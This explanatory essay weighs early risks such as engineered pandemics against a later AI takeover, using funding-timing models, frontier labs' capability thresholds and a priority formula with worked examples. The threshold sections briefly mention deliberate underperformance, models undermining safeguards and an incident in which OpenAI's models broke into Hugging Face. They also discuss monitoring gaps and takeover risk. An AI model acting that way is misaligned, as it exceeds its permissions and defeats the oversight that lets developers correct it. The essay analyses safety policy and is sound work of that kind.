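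In the model, investment growth and the diminishing returns to extra spending in any one year favour saving. But research and influence take time to build up, and influence becomes more expensive as more people compete for it, which favours spending soon. The chance that AI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, so preparation adds little at first, then a lot, then little again. Near the end there may be a "fire alarm", when the funder learns that AI is about to arrive and can spend most of what is left.

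The table gives their best guesses for the share of the money to spend each year between 2022 and 2030. The figures in brackets show how much better the best plan does than spending a constant 4% a year.

| Difficulty of making AI go well | Median arrival in 2030 | Median arrival in 2040 | Median arrival in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38% better) | 18% (18% better) | 15% (12% better) |
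| Medium | 30% (39% better) | 12% (15% better) | 10% (12% better) |
| Hard | 35% (12% better) | 8% (6% better) | 5% (2% better) |

These spending rates are approximate, and the article's figures differ by a few percentage points between passages. But they are all higher than the community's spending at the time, which Cook and Corlouer estimated at no more than 3% a year. Spending too slowly is a much worse mistake if AI arrives early, which is another form of the asymmetry that Delaney describes. The bracketed figures don't show how bad it would be to spend too fast and then find that AI was late. Cook and Corlouer also looked for plans that work across many different sets of assumptions, and those plans also involved spending faster than the community was.

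The model includes earlier dangers such as pandemics only through a discount rate, because they might make the work on AI irrelevant. A higher rate makes it better to spend sooner. So on this model, someone who takes the earlier risks more seriously should be quicker to spend money meant for AI risk.

When the fire alarm gave six months' warning and the funder spent a tenth of its money in that time, the best plan did 36% better than with no warning. With a year's warning and a fifth of the money spent, it did 56% better. These gains depend on the funder recognising the alarm and having somewhere useful to spend the money at short notice.

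The results are now mainly of interest as an earlier estimate. Cook and Corlouer stress that the results depend on guesses and admit that the model deals poorly with research by outsiders, which matters more when AI is further off. Funders can also lose money while they wait to spend it. Cook and Corlouer named the FTX Foundation as a funder that had to decide when to make its grants. Less than three weeks after their article was published, the cryptocurrency company behind the foundation filed for bankruptcy.

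### Waiting for a dangerous capability

A developer that sets a *capability threshold* postpones an expensive safeguard until its models can do something specific and dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first policy based on such thresholds in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic described safeguards for the next level in detail and left later levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would reach them. Option value is a good reason to wait like this, so long as the company notices in time that its models have reached the threshold and can then put the safeguards in place.

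The current safety frameworks cover different dangers. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since July, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI has thresholds for some risk categories and is only researching others.

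| Danger | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Yes, with nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large-scale manipulation | No | Yes | No |
| AI that automates AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned AI | Yes, where it could commit serious sabotage | A lower-level threshold for stealth and awareness of its situation | Research only |

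All three cover biological weapons, but they treat misaligned AI less consistently. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards among the subjects for which the company was still developing tests. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that cyber was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

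The timing of the safeguards also suits misuse better than misalignment. Criminals can't use a model until a company releases it or somebody steals it, so a developer has until release to prepare for most of them. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company before release. Google DeepMind's framework requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. For a model that can automate AI research, it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use, but not as a condition of developing the model further. It requires security for the model's weights in both cases.

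### What happened when a model reached the threshold

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its rule at very short notice. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that after a few days of tests, the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help. No earlier OpenAI model had been assessed above High, the level below. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level.

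The rule led OpenAI to stop internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and to extend its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Part of the reason was an earlier incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

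But many of the safeguards were not ready when OpenAI needed them. The critical post had pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. In August the company was still moving work to more secure systems, and it acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training runs that used tools. Society could probably recover if a company noticed a few weeks late that a model had crossed a cyber threshold, but that delay might have been too long if the model had been able and willing to take over.

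A developer can allow for such delays by setting an alert threshold below the dangerous level, as Google DeepMind does. If a company tests its models every six months and needs nine months to build the safeguards, it has to set the threshold at least 15 months of progress below the dangerous level. If AI then begins to improve twice as fast, it covers that distance in seven and a half months. In the worst case, the company runs its test six months after the model passes the alert threshold, which leaves six weeks for nine months of work. Developers already have this case in mind, since Anthropic would treat a doubling of the pace as one sign of reaching its own threshold for automated AI research.

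Google DeepMind says it may test more often or move its alarms if progress speeds up. It also says it may wait until a model reaches the threshold to decide on specific safeguards. Waiting avoids building the wrong safeguards but leaves less time to build the ones it needs. In 2024, Anthropic found that it couldn't use its methods to predict confidently how much margin it had left.

It is also hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February, it said the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial was inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.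 In uncertain cases Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards, which is sensible when they are not too burdensome.

The acceptable chance of missing a threshold depends on how much harm a miss would cause. Suppose a safeguard costs 10, and a company that builds it early has an even chance of building the wrong one and having to pay again. Waiting for the threshold then saves 5 on average. If a miss leads to a recoverable crisis with a loss of 50, the company can accept a 10% chance of missing the threshold. If it leads to a takeover with a loss 800 times as large, the acceptable chance is one in 8,000. No company's tests are nearly that reliable, so waiting for a threshold works reasonably well for cyberattacks but would be reckless as the main protection against a takeover.

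A threshold also protects people only if the company keeps to it, and companies like to keep their options open. In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In the current one, it separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it doesn't yet match. Neither promise would apply if Anthropic were in a close race with a competitor that lacked strong safety measures.

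Anthropic's reason is that if one company stops while others carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast" to upset some people. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy. GovAI thinks it is better on balance to be honest about this than to keep promises that the company wouldn't follow. That seems right, but the change leaves the public with less protection than the original policy appeared to give and strengthens the case for a law that applies to every developer.

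OpenAI has begun to rely less on waiting for a model to cross a risk threshold. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under this rule, a developer that doesn't know whether a model is dangerous would have to find out before training it further, instead of continuing until a test gives a warning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

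## What happens when all the factors go into one calculation?

A company that waits for a threshold is weighing one safeguard against one danger. A funder choosing between an early risk and a late one has more to compare, because the two can differ in probability, loss, neglectedness and how useful present work will turn out to be. One formula combines all four:

value of an extra unit of work = p × L × n / r.

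Here p is the probability that the disaster happens unless work prevents it, and L is the size of the loss. As in Cotton-Barratt's formula, n is the relevance of present work, r is the total work that everyone will do before the danger arrives, and dividing by r applies the logarithmic rule. Unlike his formula, this one includes L and omits the small term for differences in difficulty.

The inputs below are invented to show how the formula works. One unit of work is 1,000 researcher-years. The formula gives the value of adding much less than a unit, such as one researcher-year, expressed as a rate per unit.

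| | Early risk | Late risk |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 10% |
| Loss | 1 | 10 |
| Relevance of present work | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total expected work | 1 | 5 |
| Value of extra work | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Extra work does twice as much good against the early risk, even though the expected loss from the late risk is five times as large. The late risk will also receive five times as much work, which cancels out its larger expected loss, and work done on it now loses half its value because it comes too soon.

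The loss ratio would be ten if a takeover killed all eight billion people and a pandemic killed 800 million, far more than any pandemic on record. With the pandemic of ten million deaths used in earlier examples, the ratio is 800, and the late risk outweighs the early one by 40 to 1.

### Changing one input at a time

The formula only multiplies and divides, so a twofold change to any one input can remove the early risk's lead. The two risks are equal in priority if the late loss is 20 instead of 10, if the late probability is 20% instead of 10%, or if present work on the late risk is fully relevant. If both risks will receive equal work, extra work is worth 0.5 against the late risk and still 0.2 against the early one, so the late risk leads by 2.5 to 1.

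Transfer could make up that difference. If a share t of the early work also counts as late work, early work in the equal-work case is worth 0.2 + 0.5t, which matches late work's 0.5 when t is 60%. Better security for model weights might transfer that well, but screening DNA orders almost certainly wouldn't. Late work can transfer too. With the original inputs, it is worth as much as early work if half of it also counts against the early risk.

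Pre-emption matters much less. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some other event, such as a permanent ban on advanced AI, removes the late risk first. The value of late work then falls from 0.1 to 0.095, and the early risk's lead grows from 2:1 to about 2.1:1. Even this small correction counts pre-emption twice if the 10% is already the chance that people will have to face the late risk, as it would be in Cotton-Barratt's formula.

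### Dividing a larger budget

The 2 to 1 lead applies only to the next small amount of work. Suppose a government adds eight units of work, or 8,000 researcher-years, across the two fields. Once the early risk has received x of these units and the late risk y, further work is worth 0.2/(1 + x) on the early risk and 0.5/(5 + y) on the late one.

The government should give the first new unit entirely to the early risk. After that, further work on either risk is worth 0.1, and the government should keep the two values equal by giving the early risk two units for every five it gives the late one. The remaining seven units split that way, so the early risk gets three units in total and the late risk gets five.

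This split produces a total gain of 0.2 ln 4 + 0.5 ln 2, or about 0.62. Giving all eight units to the early risk gains 0.44, while giving them all to the late risk gains 0.48. A government that spent its whole budget on the early risk because of the 2 to 1 result would therefore do worse than one that ignored the early risk. Giving four units to each risk would gain only about 1% less than the best split, so the government doesn't need very accurate inputs to avoid the worst mistakes.

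The split of three and five assumes that new work on the late risk uses up the best opportunities as fast as other work does, even though it is only half as relevant. Cotton-Barratt instead weights the total amount of work by relevance, so a half-relevant unit counts as half a unit. Returns on the late risk then diminish more slowly, and the best split is about 2.2 and 5.8.

### Can anyone estimate the probabilities?

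Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a sound way to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past events are similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a large asteroid that nobody has seen, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and the efforts to govern it will develop. Estimates of extinction risk therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers".

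In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among experienced forecasters was 0.38%. These figures are now more useful as evidence of disagreement than as estimates of the risk.

If the experts' range replaces the 10% in the worked example, the early risk leads by 80 to 1 at the bottom of the range and by 1.7 to 1 at the top. With the 800-fold loss, the two risks tie exactly at the bottom, and the late risk leads by 48 to 1 at the top. The experts' disagreement greatly changes the size of the lead but, in these two cases, doesn't reverse it.

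Past forecasts also can't show whom to trust about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives an answer below 1%. Showing that the first was better would take about a hundred million forecasts on one standard scoring method and about a trillion on another. Someone could therefore greatly exaggerate small risks and still have an excellent record.

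Molly Hickman (2024) argues in a reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, that words are worse than numbers because people disagree about what "negligible" means. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. After such an attack, this person would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000. Hickman doesn't mention the inconsistency, but it helps her case, because nobody could have found it if the person had only called the risk "negligible".

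Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus, which has an obvious stake in the question. Her best example is the site's forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% by 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for geopolitics, and doubt whether skill at it carries over to predicting extinction.

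They object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of such numbers, but they allow that forecasts may help private decision-makers. A charity choosing between two grants is a private decision-maker, and its choice implies an estimate of the chance of a takeover even if it declines to give one. With the 800-fold loss and the other original inputs, the two risks are equal when that chance is 0.25%, so a charity that accepts those inputs and prefers the pandemic grant is acting as though the chance is lower.

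A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if people were certain to deflect any large asteroid heading for Earth, the forecast risk would be close to zero, but that would be a terrible reason to stop preparing to deflect one. In the formula, p has to be the risk if the work doesn't succeed, whereas published forecasts usually allow for the work people expect. If people have an even chance of solving the late problem in time, a forecast of 10% corresponds to a p of 20%. That alone would make the two risks come out equal in the worked example, unless the early figure needed the same correction. The commenter doubted that anyone could define this baseline risk for AI, since companies try to make their products controllable anyway.

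Other critics reject the use of expected value for extinction risks. In *Rethinking expected value*, one participant argued that an insurance company can rely on averages because it has millions of customers, while humanity faces extinction only once. Another replied that a person who buys life insurance also dies only once, and still has good reason to buy it. The first participant's objection matters to a funder who wants to be confident of having helped, because a single grant will almost certainly make no difference to whether a takeover happens. Some early work, such as repairing the software of particular hospitals, offers that confidence, but a small grant for research on engineered pandemics mostly doesn't.

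The loss can be just as speculative as the probability. Some estimates of the value of preventing extinction count as many as 10⁵² future people, and a loss that large gives the late risk priority whatever the other inputs are. Thorstad objects that ordinary population models predict decline, not endless growth. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that giving such a future even a 1% chance only divides the result by a hundred, which hardly matters next to 10⁵². On his blog, Reflective Altruism, Thorstad complains that his critics assign these probabilities with little new argument. This dispute doesn't affect the 40 to 1 result, which counted only people alive today.

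### How much depends on logarithmic returns?

Cotton-Barratt warned that his models' results depended quite a bit on the logarithmic assumption. The next table shows how the worked example changes if doubling the total work in a field lowers the value of an extra unit by more or less than half, assuming that the first unit in each field would be equally effective.

| Fall in the value of extra work when total work doubles | Result |
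|---|---|
| None | Late risk wins by 2.5 to 1 |
| 29% | Late risk wins by 1.1 to 1 |
| 50% (logarithmic rule) | Early risk wins by 2 to 1 |
| 75% | Early risk wins by 10 to 1 |

The two draw level when doubling the work lowers the value by about a third.

Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* (2022) defends the rule with evidence from mathematics. A roughly constant percentage of open conjectures was proved each year while the number of mathematicians grew exponentially, so each doubling of effort solved about the same share. Kwa accepts that the rule fails for simple, repetitive tasks such as hauling away rubbish, and for problems where extra work achieves little because nobody has a way to begin. The mathematician Richard Hamming gave this lack of a starting point as the reason nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel or teleportation.

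One commenter on Kwa's article called the rule an "ignorance prior", a starting assumption for people who know little about a problem. When COVID appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, since neither sum could pay for distributing doses to billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference. Another commenter had studied how people could adapt to extreme heat and found no organisations to fund. The formula gives its highest values to tiny fields like this one, where a funder may find nobody to hire.

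Some people see no way to begin working on takeover. A commenter reported that MIRI, the alignment institute, could see no promising approach to the core of the problem. If a funder sees only a 50% chance that any present approach could succeed, the early risk's lead in the worked example doubles to 4 to 1.

Replacing the rule with a single best guess about difficulty would be a mistake. Suppose researchers will do 5,000 researcher-years of work and someone guesses that the problem needs 5,100. Another hundred researcher-years would then seem certain to solve it. Under the earlier example's range of difficulty, from 100 to a million researcher-years, that extra hundred adds only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success. Fin Moorhouse (posting as finm, 2024) made this argument in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*. Cotton-Barratt replied in a comment that a single guess can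 also make extra work look less useful than it is. If the guess were 50,000, the same hundred researcher-years would appear worthless.

### How invented inputs go wrong

Even people who accept the formula can use it to confirm what they already believe. Lizka Vaintrob calls this "conclusion-laundering" in *ITN 201* (2025). She finds such estimates useful for comparing narrow, similar problems, such as malaria and diabetes, but trusts them less when the problems are broad, speculative or very different in kind. Her caution applies to comparing an engineered pandemic with an AI takeover, since both are broad and speculative and they differ greatly in kind.

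A common mistake is to define a problem broadly when estimating the loss and narrowly when counting the work. A funder might count the loss from every way that AI could take over but include only the staff of AI safety charities in r, leaving out AI companies, universities and governments. If this error reduced the late risk's total work from 5 to 1, it would turn a 2 to 1 advantage for the early risk into a 2.5 to 1 advantage for the late one.

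Vaintrob recommends changing several inputs together in the way that a different view of the world would change them. Someone who expects a takeover soon would raise its probability, think present work more relevant and expect less of it before the deadline. Someone who thinks takeover distant and unlikely would do the opposite:

| View of takeover | Probability | Relevance | Total work | Result |
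|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 0.5 | 5 | Early risk wins by 2 to 1 |
| Likely and soon | 20% | 0.8 | 2 | Late risk wins by 4 to 1 |
| Unlikely and distant | 2% | 0.2 | 20 | Early risk wins by 100 to 1 |

No single change in the last two rows is extreme, but the results differ by a factor of 400. Two funders who disagree this much would do better to discuss when a takeover might happen than to argue about the formula.

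Multiplying averages can also mislead when the inputs are correlated. Moorhouse imagines a box that is equally likely to contain a nearly impossible puzzle with a $1,000 prize or an easy one with a $1 prize. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about a half, so multiplying them gives about $250 as the value of trying. The true value is no more than about a dollar, because the large prize comes with the nearly impossible puzzle.

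The same could be true of takeover. Suppose its probability is equally likely to be 18% or 2%, and the relevance of present work is 0.1 in the dangerous case and 0.9 in the safe one. The averages are still 10% and 0.5, but the early risk now leads by 5.6 to 1. If the two relevance values are swapped, so that present work is more relevant in the dangerous case, the lead falls to 1.2 to 1. This second pattern seems more likely, because a takeover that comes soon would probably involve systems like today's.

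Choosing the highest estimate adds another bias, the optimizer's curse. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high* applies it to existential risk estimates and points out that it makes no difference whether the errors come from bad luck or made-up numbers. Suppose ten projects are each worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 5 or 15. At least one estimate will almost certainly be 15, so the project the funder picks will look 50% better than it is. Estimates for takeover are probably much less accurate than estimates for hospital cyberattacks, so a funder should be more suspicious when a takeover project narrowly ranks first. The bias is less likely to account for a lead of 40 to 1, though that lead still depends on the probability being roughly right.

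### Why two people can rightly choose differently

The formula treats everyone's work as interchangeable, which is reasonable for money but not for people's careers. Suppose a virologist's year is worth a full year of ordinary work against a pandemic but a fifth of a year against a takeover. A machine-learning engineer's year is worth a quarter of a year against the pandemic and a full year against the takeover. With the original inputs, the virologist contributes 0.2 by working on the pandemic and 0.02 by working on the takeover, while the engineer contributes 0.05 and 0.1. They should choose different risks even if they agree about every input. Each has a *comparative advantage* in the risk they should choose, meaning they give up less by working on it than the other would.

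How much more productive the virologist must be in pandemic work to justify staying there depends on how much higher a priority the late risk is. In the equal-work case, where the late risk leads by 2.5 to 1, she should stay with pandemics only if she is more than 2.5 times as productive there as she would be against takeover. With the 800-fold loss and the original amounts of work, she would need to be more than 40 times as productive. A commenter on Kwa's article thought it would be surprising if a person's suitability for different problems varied by more than a hundredfold. The commenter added that being a hundred times better than other virologists is little evidence of such a gap, because she might also be unusually good at AI work.

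When both risks are terminal, the required advantage is often much smaller. *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* applies the rule for dividing a budget between terminal risks to careers. If AI has a 90% chance of ending the world and pandemics a 10% chance, someone has to be able to reduce pandemic risk by nine times as much as AI risk to justify working on pandemics. If neither risk is above 10%, hardly any advantage is needed.

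*A pseudo mathematical formulation of direct work choice* (2022) proposes a looser rule for AI and biological extinction risks. If AI is less than ten times as dangerous, people should choose between the two according to their skills. If it is a hundred times as dangerous, nearly everyone should work on AI, with exceptions for people such as a politically influential virology professor. But the post defines a person's effectiveness as how much they would reduce the probability of extinction. That figure already reflects the size of each risk, so giving the larger risk extra weight counts its size twice.

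The post quotes an argument that even most biologists who care about the long-term future should move to AI, because AI safety and governance need a wide range of skills. This argument is stronger for a biology student, who can still choose what to learn, than for someone with twenty years' experience of vaccine trials. The post also treats a person's effectiveness against AI risk as zero if they can't find a job in the field, though it notes that this may be temporary.
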